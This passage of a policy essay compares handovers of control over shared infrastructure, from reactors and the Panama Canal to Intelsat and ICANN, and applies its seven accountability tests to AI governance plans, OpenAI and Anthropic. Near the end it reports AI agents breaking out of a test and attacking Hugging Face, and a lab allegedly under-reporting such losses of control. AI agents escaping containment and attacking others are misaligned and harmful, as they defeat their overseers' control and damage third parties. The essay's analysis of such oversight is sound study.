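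In Metro Libre's *Río Indio* (2026), Florentino Chirú, one of the protesters, says the Authority should first have asked people whether they wanted to leave their homes and farms. By his count, more than 500 people from ten communities protested on 26 September. A farmers' organization accused the Authority of secrecy and deceit. La Estrella de Panamá's *Cambio de mando en el Canal de Panamá reaviva el conflicto* (2026) puts opposition at 80 per cent of farming communities in the middle part of the valley. That figure counts communities, so it doesn't show how many of the 550 families would refuse to move.

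Both accounts can be accurate. The Authority may have listened carefully to the families about the value of a house or the location of a new cemetery without giving them a chance to reject the dam. In Bovens's terms, this was consultation rather than accountability.

The Authority was also unable or unwilling to give a basic measure of progress. When TVN asked how many families had signed agreements, received compensation or moved, the Authority described the process but gave no numbers. Few or none may have signed. Publishing that would have caused the Authority little trouble and would have let outsiders check whether families were accepting the terms.

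Meanwhile, the Authority has awarded contracts for three access roads totalling about 27 kilometres, and expects work to begin in the next dry season. In the current financial year it plans to spend $82 million on the project, move the first families and seek bids for the dam, according to Metro Libre's *El Canal arrancará el proyecto de Río Indio en el año 2027*. In September the Authority and other state bodies formed a committee to make sure the Authority keeps its promises on compensation, as Panamá América's *Río Indio* (2026) reports. The committee may help if it brings in the ministries that run schools and clinics, but it can't judge independently because its members belong to the same state that wants the reservoir.

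A national referendum wouldn't necessarily protect the families either, because the 2 million people who would get the water could easily outvote 550 households. An independent tribunal would help more if it could delay the flooding until the Authority had provided the promised land and homes. Unlike the villagers whom the United States removed to make way for the canal and its lake more than a century ago, the families can vote for the government responsible and use its courts. But a few hundred families have little influence on elections, and the Authority's independence protects it from politicians who might support them.

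### Two private ports beside a public canal

The Authority runs the waterway, but Panama Ports Company, a subsidiary of the Hong Kong conglomerate CK Hutchison, ran the container ports of Balboa and Cristóbal, at the canal's Pacific and Atlantic ends. Panama granted the concession in 1997 and renewed it in 2021 for another 25 years. According to The Business Times' *Li Ka-Shing’s port unit starts arbitration against Panama* (2026), the company held 90 per cent of the business and the Panamanian state 10 per cent.

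Controlling the ports did not give an operator control of the canal. The Authority's traffic controllers direct all ships in the canal and the adjacent ports, and the constitution requires the Authority's approval for any port development along the banks. A port operator could overcharge a shipping line for unloading containers or give its own customers the best berths, but it had no legal power to decide which ships went through the locks. But it could have learned a lot about cargo, and an uncooperative operator at both ends of the canal could have disrupted trade that depended on moving containers between ships.

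On 29 January 2026 Panama's Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the law approving the 1997 contract, its amendments and the extension were all unconstitutional. It objected to the company's exclusive privileges and tax exemptions. When the ruling took effect on 23 February, President José Raúl Mulino ordered the state to occupy the terminals. Panama then gave two other private operators concessions of up to 18 months, as PortNews' *CK Hutchison launches separate $1.5bn-plus arbitration over Panama Canal ports* reports. APM Terminals, part of the Danish shipping group Maersk, took over Balboa, and Terminal Investment Limited, which belongs to the shipping company MSC, took over Cristóbal.

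Together, the two ports therefore went from one private operator to two, with a short period of state control in between. Panama says that bidders for the next contracts can each win only one of the existing terminals, and that it will also invite bids for new ones, according to The Maritime Executive's *CK Hutchison Ups the Ante Starting Second $1.5B Arbitration Against Panama* (2026). This could give shipping lines a real choice between operators. It would help less if shipping companies owned the winning bidders, as they do the temporary operators, because rival lines would then have to trust a competitor with their cargo.

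The ruling confirms that a public owner can hold to account a private company that operates beside its asset, but it came 29 years after the contract and five years after the renewal. Panama's own legislature had approved the privileges, and if they were unconstitutional, they had been so from the start. An earlier review would have been cheaper, because Panama now faces two large claims. Panama Ports Company began arbitration under the contract in early February and by March was asking for at least $2 billion. On 20 August CK Hutchison began a separate case under an investment treaty, seeking more than $1.5 billion. The two claims may overlap, and companies often ask for more than they expect to win. But if both succeeded in full, Panama would owe more than the canal paid the national treasury for 2025. The *Winstar* decision exposed American regulators to a similar risk.

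### Pressure from Washington and Beijing

CK Hutchison argues that Panama turned against it in early 2025, suddenly investigating it and abandoning an earlier legal defence of its port concession. At the time, Donald Trump had just returned to the White House and was claiming that China influenced the canal. He threatened to take the canal back and demanded free passage for American warships. Panama rejected both demands, but The Straits Times' *Hong Kong’s CK Hutchison seeks $1.9 billion for loss of Panama assets* notes that the concession was annulled after Trump's pressure, as he had wanted.

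The timing doesn't prove that American pressure decided the case. The court ruled unanimously, on constitutional grounds that any Panamanian critic of the contract could have raised. But Panama had kept the contract since 1997 and had only recently renewed it, so even if the ruling was legally sound, it seems likely that the pressure at least made officials more willing to challenge the contract.

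China also tried to influence the outcome. Beijing warned Panama of a "heavy price", asked state companies to halt talks on new projects there and advised shipping firms to send cargo by other routes where they could. According to The Maritime Executive, the Chinese shipping company COSCO suspended some services to Panama, and critics accused China of detaining more Panamanian-registered ships in its ports.

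Grant and Keohane would class both campaigns as coercion, since neither government had a recognized right to judge who should run Panama's ports. A 1977 treaty does require Panama to keep the canal neutral and open to ships of all nations, and a condition added by the US Senate allows the United States to use force to reopen the canal if it closes. This residual duty has a powerful enforcer, but it concerns passage through the canal, and the choice of operator for a container port doesn't obviously break it.

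The Authority's constitutional independence stops a Panamanian president from dismissing directors who displease him, but it offers little protection when a foreign president threatens the whole country. Panama depends on the United States and China for much of the canal's traffic, and both can influence Panama's decisions without being accountable to its voters.

Foreign investors have another advantage over many Panamanians. Under the investment treaty, CK Hutchison can ask international arbitrators to order Panama to pay for the ports. A farmer who loses her land to the Río Indio reservoir and thinks her compensation is too low has no such treaty and would have to begin in Panama's courts.

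## Tests for telling a broadening from a change of owner

Small countries that used Intelsat, owners of .com names and families in the Río Indio valley all depended on a holder of power they hadn't chosen. A few recurring factors, such as whether anyone outside could dismiss the holder, determined whether a handover improved the position of such people. Each of the seven tests below comes from a success or a failure in the record. Readers can apply them to the terms of a handover before it happens or to its results years later. Results are better evidence, because several of these arrangements proved weaker than their terms suggested.

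### Removing and supervising the holder

A new holder passes the removal test if people outside its own circle can dismiss its leaders or reverse its decisions soon enough to matter. Panamanians held four of the nine seats on the Panama Canal Commission's board but could not outvote the American majority, which voted as the Defense Department directed. Panama's 2006 referendum met the test because voters could have stopped the new locks.

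A new board can appear to broaden accountability without doing so. SpaceNews reported that all shareholders would elect the privatized Intelsat's board and that most directors would be independent. But the poor countries that relied on the company had no vote as customers. When SES later bought Intelsat, holders of about 73 per cent of the shares agreed in advance to vote for the deal, according to ITSO (2026).

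To pass the supervision test, a supervisor needs income that the holder can't cut off, and the power to sue the holder or withdraw something it needs. Fees from the industry are acceptable if the law sets them. A long membership list isn't enough. ITSO has 149 member states, but it had a tiny staff and came to depend on money from the company it supervised. California's attorney general passes because he could sue ICANN on his own.

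### Duties that outlast an owner

The test is whether an unrelated buyer of a bankrupt owner's assets would still have to perform the owner's duties and could afford to. USEC's promise to keep its Ohio plant open lapsed when a rating agency downgraded its debt. Intelsat's duties remained in force through a buyout, a bankruptcy and a takeover, and since 2008 its licences have bound any successor to them.

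A duty passes this test if a law or licence binds every later owner to it, the owner can't trigger its exceptions, and someone has set aside money or equipment to keep the service going. Intelsat's duty passes only in part, because the FCC never gave ITSO a claim on any satellites. Years of compliance are weak evidence of a pass when complying costs the owner little.

### Leaving and finding out

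A .com owner can choose among many registrars, but all of them pay Verisign the same wholesale price. The exit test is therefore met only if users can move to a supplier that doesn't depend on the same holder, and if moving is less of a burden than the harm they want to escape. The best evidence of this is that the holder improved its terms after users left.

Treating rival sellers fairly doesn't always give buyers more choice. A U.S. Senate report argued that no single competitor should keep INTELSAT's intergovernmental privileges, but removing them did not bring a new supplier to countries that no other company served.

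A body that coordinates a whole industry can sometimes pass this test. *ICANN, Inc* points out that nobody has to adopt an open standards organization's standards, so the organization has to produce ones that people want. ICANN's users could in theory set up a competing list of top-level domains, but Mueller calls this a costly and unlikely "nuclear option".

Whoever holds control passes the information test if an outsider they do not want to help can get a particular document in time to use it, and can appeal a refusal. The test is based on two requests. A competitor obtained NSF's agreement with its backbone contractor by asking for it, while ICANN refused to let the regional address registries inspect its records on the .org sale.

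Publishing a great deal does not show that a handover broadened accountability. BTW Media complains that counting ICANN's meetings and reports only measures activity, and proposes a public record of corrections instead. The record would list how often ICANN changed a decision after a challenge, how long the change took, who paid and whether the same fault came back. It would also separate corrections ICANN made willingly from those a review forced on it.

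Such a record would help with most of the tests, but a low rate of reversals can mean either good decisions or a useless appeal system, since many complaints deserve to fail. The record would also leave out people who gave up because of the cost.

### Gains, losses and bystanders

The government sold its enrichment business, then spent hundreds of millions of dollars to keep the industry going. A handover passes the test of gains and losses if the people who carry the risk also share the profits, or if they have a funded claim to compensation when things go wrong. The common fund for reactor accidents passes this test for losses up to the fund's limit.

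A high sale price can be misleading, as it was for USEC, because part of the money may already have belonged to the government. Efficiency gains can mislead too. ITSO (2026) values the benefits of combining SES and Intelsat at €2.4 billion, or 85 per cent of the price of Intelsat's shares. The owners will keep these gains unless competition or a price limit makes them share.

The last test concerns people who are affected but aren't customers. Reactor licensing passes because neighbours had a right to hearings and appeals even if they bought their electricity elsewhere. Meetings about compensation in the Río Indio valley fail if the families can't reject the dam.

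Representatives can also be too remote from the people they speak for. *ICANN, Inc* reports that in 2009 the regional bodies behind ICANN's committee for individual users admitted only organizations. ICANN had accredited 82 such organizations in six years, and at least half were local chapters of the Internet Society.

Some people think an organization's direct users can govern it without giving outsiders a say. The Technology Policy Institute (2014) reviewed bodies other than ICANN that set standards or coordinate an industry, and found that direct users governed virtually all of them, with generally good results. In the institute's *ICANN Chair Responds to TPI’s ICANN Accountability Concerns*, ICANN's chair objects that serving only registries and registrars would make ICANN a trade association, which might raise its members' revenue at the expense of security.

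The institute's finding is a good reason not to rule out a small group of well-informed users as supervisors. But we can't tell from good results for users how everyone else fared. That matters more for some technologies than others, because a badly run reactor can do far more harm to bystanders than a badly run list of addresses.

### The six handovers compared

In the table, 2 means that most of the people affected had effective protection of this kind, 1 means that only some had it or that it was weak, and 0 means that hardly anyone had it. The exit scores cover only direct users. "Before" refers to the custodian's last years, and "after" refers to the arrangement that replaced the custodian.

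| Handover | Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear reactors | Removal | 1: voters could act only through Congress | 2: regulators could refuse licences and courts could overrule regulators |
| | Supervision | 0: the Commission supervised itself | 1: legal powers, but until 1974 the regulator also promoted reactors |
| | Lasting duties | 1: public money, but no fixed duty to neighbours | 1: shared accident insurance, up to a limit |
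| | Exit | 0: the government owned every reactor | 0: most utilities were local monopolies |
| | Information | 0: the Commission controlled all technical information | 2: hearings and published safety reports |
| | Gains and losses | 1: taxpayers paid and owned the technology | 1: owners profited, and accident claims had a limit |
| | Non-customers | 0: neighbours had no right to a hearing | 2: neighbours could demand hearings and appeal |
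| | Total | 3 | 9 |
| Internet backbone | Removal | 1: NSF could replace its operator | 0: only owners could replace managers |
| | Supervision | 2: an inspector general had access to the files | 1: competition authorities could stop mergers only |
| | Lasting duties | 1: a contract with gaps | 0: no duty to exchange traffic |
| | Exit | 0: most traffic between regions crossed one backbone | 2: most direct customers could switch |
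| | Information | 1: a rival obtained the contract, but late | 0: nondisclosure agreements hid peering terms |
| | Gains and losses | 1: researchers benefited, and so did a favoured contractor | 1: service grew, but small networks faced higher charges |
| | Non-customers | 1: anyone could comment on NSF's plan | 0: no forum for people who bought no service |
| | Total | 7 | 4 |
| Uranium enrichment | Removal | 2: officials overruled the corporation on Russian deliveries | 1: officials could replace it as agent, but not run its plants |
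| | Supervision | 1: outside safety regulation began only in 1997 | 1: a safety regulator, but weak oversight of Russian purchases |
| | Lasting duties | 1: public money, but the board discussed closing a plant | 1: the Russian purchases lasted, but the promise on plants did not |
| | Exit | 1: utilities could buy from Europe | 1: utilities could still buy from Europe |
| | Information | 1: board records open, costs withheld | 1: costs published, board records closed |
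| | Gains and losses | 1: taxpayers took the profits, workers ran hidden risks | 0: executives did well and taxpayers paid again |
| | Non-customers | 1: voters could punish politicians for a closure | 0: residents had no part in the decision |
| | Total | 8 | 5 |
| Panama Canal | Removal | 0: the American majority controlled the board | 2: Panamanians elect the government and voted on the new locks |
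| | Supervision | 1: a supervisor that answered only to Americans | 1: outside auditors, who can't block spending |
| | Lasting duties | 1: treaty duties on an operator due to leave in 1999 | 2: the constitution forbids a sale |
| | Exit | 1: other sea routes, at a cost | 1: other sea routes, at a cost |
| | Information | 1: American disclosure rules | 1: published accounts, but no count of resettlement agreements |
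| | Gains and losses | 0: low tolls for shippers, small payments to Panama | 1: large payments to Panama, while valley families lose land |
| | Non-customers | 0: Panamanians had no vote | 1: Panamanians vote, but the families can't refuse the dam |
| | Total | 4 | 9 |
| Satellites | Removal | 1: members could outvote the largest user, except on finance | 0: shareholders chose the board |
| | Supervision | 0: no outside supervisor, and immunity from lawsuits | 1: a strong licensing agency, but a weak treaty body |
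| | Lasting duties | 2: treaty duties with members' capital behind them | 1: licences bind successors, but nobody set satellites aside |
| | Exit | 1: cables and rivals, mainly for large customers | 1: more rivals, but few for remote countries |
| | Information | 1: open procedures, but no duty to produce documents | 1: financial filings and court disclosure, but closed decisions |
| | Gains and losses | 2: uniform prices shared savings with poor countries | 1: price caps for poor countries, dividends and debt from the owners |
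| | Non-customers | 1: every government voted on general policy | 0: governments could only ask others to act |
| | Total | 8 | 5 |
| Internet names and numbers | Removal | 1: one government could withhold the contract | 1: five bodies can dismiss directors, but never have |
| | Supervision | 2: the Commerce Department had money and a contract | 1: California can sue, but the community has no staff |
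| | Lasting duties | 0: the board could rewrite its bylaws | 1: some bylaws need consent, but the board postponed reviews |
| | Exit | 0: one list of top-level domains | 0: one list of top-level domains |
| | Information | 1: open meetings, weak appeals | 1: much published, but ICANN refused the .org request |
| | Gains and losses | 1: no shareholders, but costly challenges | 1: no shareholders, but costly challenges |
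| | Non-customers | 1: users could comment and advise | 1: the users' committee has one vote in five |
| | Total | 6 | 6 |

The two large gains came from a privatization and a transfer between governments, so the new holder's legal form doesn't explain them. In both cases, the people affected had almost no power over the custodian before the handover. The three handovers in which scores fell had the highest starting totals. This pattern is partly arithmetic, since a score of 3 out of 14 leaves more room for improvement than a score of 8.

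ICANN's total did not change, but one form of accountability replaced another. *ICANN, Inc* describes a board that had changed its bylaws at least twice a year for a decade. Independent review was not binding, and the head of the only company that had used it said it had cost him $5 million. The 2016 bylaws improved on these arrangements, but the Commerce Department's supervision ended at the same time.

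Mueller (2015) supported that exchange, partly because central control over names and numbers could limit people's freedom if it fell into the wrong hands. Anyone who fears a single government more than an unresponsive board would give ICANN higher marks for the period after the handover and conclude that the handover broadened control.

### When exit counts for more than voice

Adding up the marks treats all seven tests as equally important, and the verdict on the backbone depends on that choice. The backbone lost one point on each of five tests and gained two points on exit. If exit counts w times as much as any other test, the overall change is 2w − 5. With equal weights the change is −3, a loss. It becomes a broadening when exit counts more than 2.5 times as much as any other test, and at three times the weight it is +1.

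*ICANN, Inc* argues that companies respond to strong public criticism mainly because it may lead customers to leave or governments to regulate. This is a reason to give exit a high weight. But people who buy nothing from a company can't leave it. A family living beside a reactor, for example, can only use hearings, the courts and its vote.

Changing the weight of exit doesn't affect the other five verdicts, because their exit marks stayed the same. The satellite verdict is the closest to changing. Someone who took the satellite companies' testimony to GAO as proof that users had real choice might raise the later exit mark to 2. The satellite handover would then count as a broadening if exit had more than three times the weight of the other tests.

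For these reasons, the separate marks are more useful than the totals. A network operator's freedom to switch suppliers doesn't compensate someone else for losing a right to complain.

### A majority holder and four partners

Formal votes can be as misleading as board seats. From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg had a vote in the Council of the European Union that could never affect the outcome. The Banzhaf index measures a member's voting power by counting the winning groups that would lose without that member, then dividing by the total of these counts for all members.

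Suppose one member of an organization holds 52 per cent of the votes and four partners hold 12 per cent each. Under a simple majority rule, the largest member wins every vote alone. The partners lose even when all four agree, because together they have only 48 per cent. The voting power indices are 1 for the largest member and 0 for each partner.

Under a two-thirds rule, the largest member needs at least two of its four partners, because with one it has only 64 per cent. It can choose two partners in six ways, three in four ways and all four in one way, which makes 11 winning groups, and it is critical to all of them. A partner is critical only when exactly two partners join, and each partner belongs to three of the six possible pairs. The four partners therefore hold 12 critical positions and the largest member holds 11, for a total of 23. The largest member's index is 11/23, or 48 per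 cent, and each partner's is 3/23, or 13 per cent.

| Votes needed | Partners the largest member needs | Its index | Each partner's index | Share of the 32 possible groups that can win |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than half | None | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 60% | One | 79% | 5% | 47% |
| Two-thirds | Two | 48% | 13% | 34% |
| 80% | Three | 29% | 18% | 16% |
| All | Four | 20% | 20% | 3% |

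If 48 members with 1 per cent each replace the four partners, they still have no power under simple majority. Under the two-thirds rule, the largest member needs the support of any 15 of them, which is easy to get if they decide independently, and its index rises to about 94 per cent. Adding members therefore does not necessarily spread control and can even concentrate it, whereas raising the threshold from a simple majority to two-thirds gave the original partners a real part in decisions.

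The exact shares depend on the measure. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* notes that the better-known Shapley–Shubik index is comparable but not equivalent to the Banzhaf index. The Shapley–Shubik index measures how often each member turns a group into a winning one, across every order in which members might join. Under a two-thirds rule, the largest member, with four partners, does this whenever it joins third or later, so its index is 60 per cent and each partner's is 10 per cent.

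Both measures can hide a veto. In this example the largest member can block everything at every threshold, so a higher threshold lets its partners block decisions too but never lets them pass anything without it. The International Monetary Fund has the same problem. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, calculated the Banzhaf indices of its 191 members. The United States has 16.49 per cent of the votes, and its index is 23.26 per cent under simple majority. Under the 85 per cent rule for some important decisions, its index falls to 2.90 per cent, the same as Japan's. But the United States, unlike Japan, can block such a decision alone, because the other members together have only 83.51 per cent of the votes.

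A higher threshold also makes it harder to decide anything. Petróczy finds that a threshold of 58 or 59 per cent would match members' power most closely to their votes, but at 58 per cent only about 26 per cent of the possible groups of members could pass a proposal. It is therefore worth checking what happens if no proposal passes before raising a threshold. A poor country can use a power to refuse to block a vote to end its service, but that power doesn't help if the service needs a vote to continue.

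The index also assumes that members vote as if tossing coins. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this assumption against American and European election results and rejected it. When the number of voters quadruples, the chance that one vote decides an election falls to about a quarter of what it was, while the coin-toss model predicts a half. Their objection doesn't affect the simple-majority result, since a member with 52 per cent wins however the others vote. But it does affect the 94 per cent figure, because the 48 small members could stop the largest member every time if they always voted together.

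### Objections to the comparison

Six handovers are too few to establish a general law, especially with seven tests to choose from. They are also prominent, well-documented cases, and anyone who marks them already knows how they ended. If several people marked the terms independently, without reading about the results, their disagreements would at least show where the marks depend on opinion. Comparisons within a single custodian are more reliable than the totals. For example, NSF opened the backbone, but not the .com registry, to competitors, and only backbone customers can now change suppliers.

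Technology changed during every handover, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the handover. Undersea cables would have taken business from INTELSAT whoever owned it. This makes changes in prices, growth and competition harder to attribute to a handover than changes in legal rights. The legal terms of the satellite sale ended the operator's immunity from lawsuits, so we can safely attribute that change to the handover. Comparison with a similar technology that stayed with the government can also help. The government's enrichment plants had no outside safety regulator for decades after private reactors had one, which suggests that licensing, rather than a general trend towards openness, gave the reactors' neighbours their rights.

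A scorecard also contains hidden value judgements besides the weight given to exit, such as whose interests count. If only shipping companies counted, the canal's later marks for removal and gains would fall, because the companies have no vote on tolls and Panama now runs the canal for profit. Stating a reason beside each mark doesn't remove these judgements, but it lets readers change a mark they disagree with and see whether the verdict changes.

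A more basic objection is that broad control may not be desirable, because it can be slow and small groups can capture it. Eggenschwiler warns of "accountability overcrowding", when too many overlapping arrangements stop working together, and notes that the same organization may help make a decision in one place and judge it in another. According to Grant and Keohane, representation lets people judge their representatives without sharing the blame for what they did, and participation can destroy this advantage.

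*ICANN, Inc* describes an example of capture. Before 2009, the council that made policy for domains such as .com gave separate seats to trademark owners, commercial users and internet service providers. But these three groups met jointly and voted together more than 90 per cent of the time, so they usually formed a bloc of nine votes, compared with three for non-commercial users.

Giving control to a small group doesn't reliably prevent favouritism, since the Atomic Energy Commission was a small expert body and still favoured the industry it regulated. Eggenschwiler recommends organizing accountability around specific issues and involving the parties that matter to each. Reactor licensing worked roughly like this, because neighbours could intervene in the licensing decision but not in the plant's daily operation. Delay is also easier to justify for some decisions than others. A few more months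 of argument before Panama floods a valley would do much less harm than the same delay in repairing a lock.

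## The tests applied to control of advanced AI

Each of the six handovers began with a government or a consortium of governments in control. Private companies already control the leading AI systems, so there is no public body to hand them over. Control can still change hands when a company restructures or a government takes over its systems. If several governments ever build advanced AI together, someone will also have to decide who gets it when their project ends.

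OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, restructured in October 2025, and its rival Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. The shared project is only a proposal, but its terms are detailed enough to test.

### A shared project on INTELSAT's model

Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue for copying early INTELSAT to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI) in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). AGI here means AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work. Earlier writers had mostly compared an international AGI project to the wartime atomic bomb programme or to CERN, the European physics laboratory. MacAskill and Hadshar think the satellite comparison is a useful addition because AGI, like satellites, would mainly have commercial uses.

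They admire how quickly the United States and its allies reached agreement. The allies signed interim terms in 1964, two years after Congress committed the country to a global system. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 per cent, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent from other members, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. The allies accepted these terms in return for a promise of renegotiation. The permanent agreement, in force from 1973, capped the American share at 40 per cent.

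MacAskill's later plan, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), fills in the details. It has nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would pay one or more companies to build AGI and would ban the most advanced training anywhere else in their territory. Votes would follow equity:

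- The United States would hold 52 per cent, and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them.
- Countries that refrain from training such systems themselves would share 10 per cent.
- Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, but companies would not get votes.

Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). These decisions include when to put a model into use, what principles it must follow and whether to release its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

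### What 52 per cent of the votes would buy

The United States would win every ordinary vote alone, like the majority holder in the earlier voting example. The two-thirds rule is meant to restrain it on major decisions, but might not at first. Before anyone buys into the project, the founders hold 67 points of equity, and 52 of those are American. The table shows the American share of the votes at different stages. The plan doesn't make clear whether the 10 per cent reserved for other countries carries votes, so the table gives both cases.

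| Who has bought the 23 per cent | US share if the reserve has no votes | US share if the reserve has votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody, or only companies | 78% | 68% |
| Countries have bought half, and nobody the rest | 66% | 59% |
| Countries have bought all of it | 58% | 52% |

In the first row, the United States reaches two-thirds alone. If the rule instead required two-thirds of all equity, sold or unsold, the founders would need 66.7 of their 67 points, and almost any one of them could block a major decision. The treaty would have to specify which rule applies.

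The real check is therefore the condition that six founders agree, which would force the United States to persuade five partners. But the draft treaty attached to the plan omits this condition and requires only two-thirds of the vote. Even if the condition were restored, the partners could block American proposals but not pass their own.

The plan also includes physical checks. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could unlock the model. Partners could use a kill switch to stop something the United States wanted to continue, which they could not do by voting. But using one for anything short of an emergency could end the partnership.

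The allies also have more influence than their votes alone give them. Forethought notes that the United States depends on the Dutch company ASML and Taiwan's TSMC for advanced chips, whereas it needed no ally's technology to build satellites. The Netherlands could use that dependence to bargain, whatever its voting share. This advantage would shrink once the United States had enough chips, so the allies should settle their most important terms early. Taiwan could not bargain in the same way, because the plan leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely.

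### How the project would end

Members would have to replace the draft treaty within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived, so whoever appointed the committee could influence the timetable.

INTELSAT's partners got better terms the second time because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. AGI might increase that lead, and MacAskill and Hadshar accept that the United States would then be less willing to trade away later influence. Its partners would be asking for a larger share when the United States held most of the votes and needed them least. A cap on the American share that took effect automatically on a fixed date would protect them better than a promise to negotiate.

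Members could also vote to transfer the project's intellectual property to a private company. This would resemble INTELSAT's handover in 2001, but the draft lists no duties for the company and creates no body to supervise it. INTELSAT's weaker members had at least obtained lifeline contracts before INTELSAT transferred its satellites.

### Is one dominant partner better than one owner?

Forethought defends the American majority mainly as necessary to secure American participation. The United States leads in AI and could build AGI alone or leave it to its companies, and in either case other governments might have no vote at all. Members of a coalition would also insist on checks because each would fear domination by the others, and a would-be dictator would have to overcome several governments. A near-monopoly on the most advanced training could let the project slow down or pause for a few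 months without a competitor overtaking it.

MacAskill lists serious objections to his own plan. A committee of governments could be slow and make bad technical decisions, and each additional member would give spies another place to steal the model from. A single project could concentrate power and reduce innovation compared with well-regulated private companies. China might stay out and race against the project. He also concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population.

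Non-members would share in the project's value but have little control over it. Half of the reserved equity, or 5 per cent of the project, would be split equally between qualifying countries. If the project were worth $10 trillion and about 190 countries qualified, Kiribati's share of that half would be worth about $2.6 billion, or roughly $20,000 per inhabitant. But Kiribati would have no seat on the board, which is for countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment. The members would decide whether it stayed in good standing, and it would be shut out of AI-related trade if it lost that standing.

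The plan would broaden control compared with an American government project, because five allies would have to agree to major decisions. It would still narrow control compared with today's market, because it would deliberately remove rival suppliers and let one government make most decisions.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It added a commercial arm in 2019 to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed to turn that arm into an independent company and leave the nonprofit to run charitable programmes. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pressed it to change the plan.

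Under the final version, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company. It received 26 per cent of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, and will get more if the share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. The prospect of more shares gives the Foundation its own reason to want fast expansion, since a tenfold rise in that time would take growth of nearly 17 per cent a year.

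The California Attorney General (2025) put conditions into a signed agreement, including these:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk limits.
- The Foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a move out of California, and must pay for the state's review.
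- A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

Whether this was a gain depends on whether the outcome is compared with the first proposal or the old structure. The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, found the outcome substantially better than the proposal but weaker than the structure it replaced. The nonprofit used to control the management of the whole business, and OpenAI had reserved AGI for it to govern. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has final authority only over safety and security, and AGI is no longer reserved for it. But the attorneys general, who previously had only their general powers over charities, now have specific terms to enforce and regular meetings with executives.

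The Foundation's power to appoint directors comes from a special class of shares, Class N. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its whole 26 per cent stake and still control the board. But a sale would weaken that control, because other shareholders can dismiss up to a third of the board in any year by a two-thirds vote. If votes are proportional to shares and the Foundation votes its 26 per cent against a dismissal, about 90 per cent of the other shares would have to support it, compared with two-thirds after a sale.

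The Foundation's board could also give up the Class N shares altogether. California would get notice but no veto, so it would have to persuade a court to intervene. That makes the duty weaker than Intelsat's after 2008, when any successor needed a licence that included the duty.

The bigger weakness is that most of the Foundation's directors are supervising themselves. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the agreement's first year, nine of the eleven also sit on the company's board. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business.

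The nonprofit's board used its strongest power in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left. The episode shows that a legal right to dismiss someone may be ineffective if staff threaten to leave. It doesn't show how the board would act against a dangerous product, because a later review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety.

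### California takes OpenAI to court

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction) broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the Foundation and the company. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had told the public about only 27 of these.

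OpenAI says California's lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The case is good evidence that OpenAI has a supervisor willing to act. It is weaker evidence that the 2025 agreement is effective, because the reported claims concern unfair business practices and public nuisance, for which the state could sue any company. The case also casts doubt on how much information the agreement provides. *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material,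 blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, the public is unlikely to learn more.

The fines may not worry OpenAI. The law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the fines would total $400,000. A court could count the violations differently and reach a much larger sum. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter more, since it could restrict the company's work.

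The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". This representation is odd because only the voters of Delaware, a state of about a million people, can vote her out.

### Anthropic's trust and its new shareholders

Anthropic was never a charity and set up its own system of accountability instead. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of people the company affects and against its stated mission. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, chooses some of the directors.

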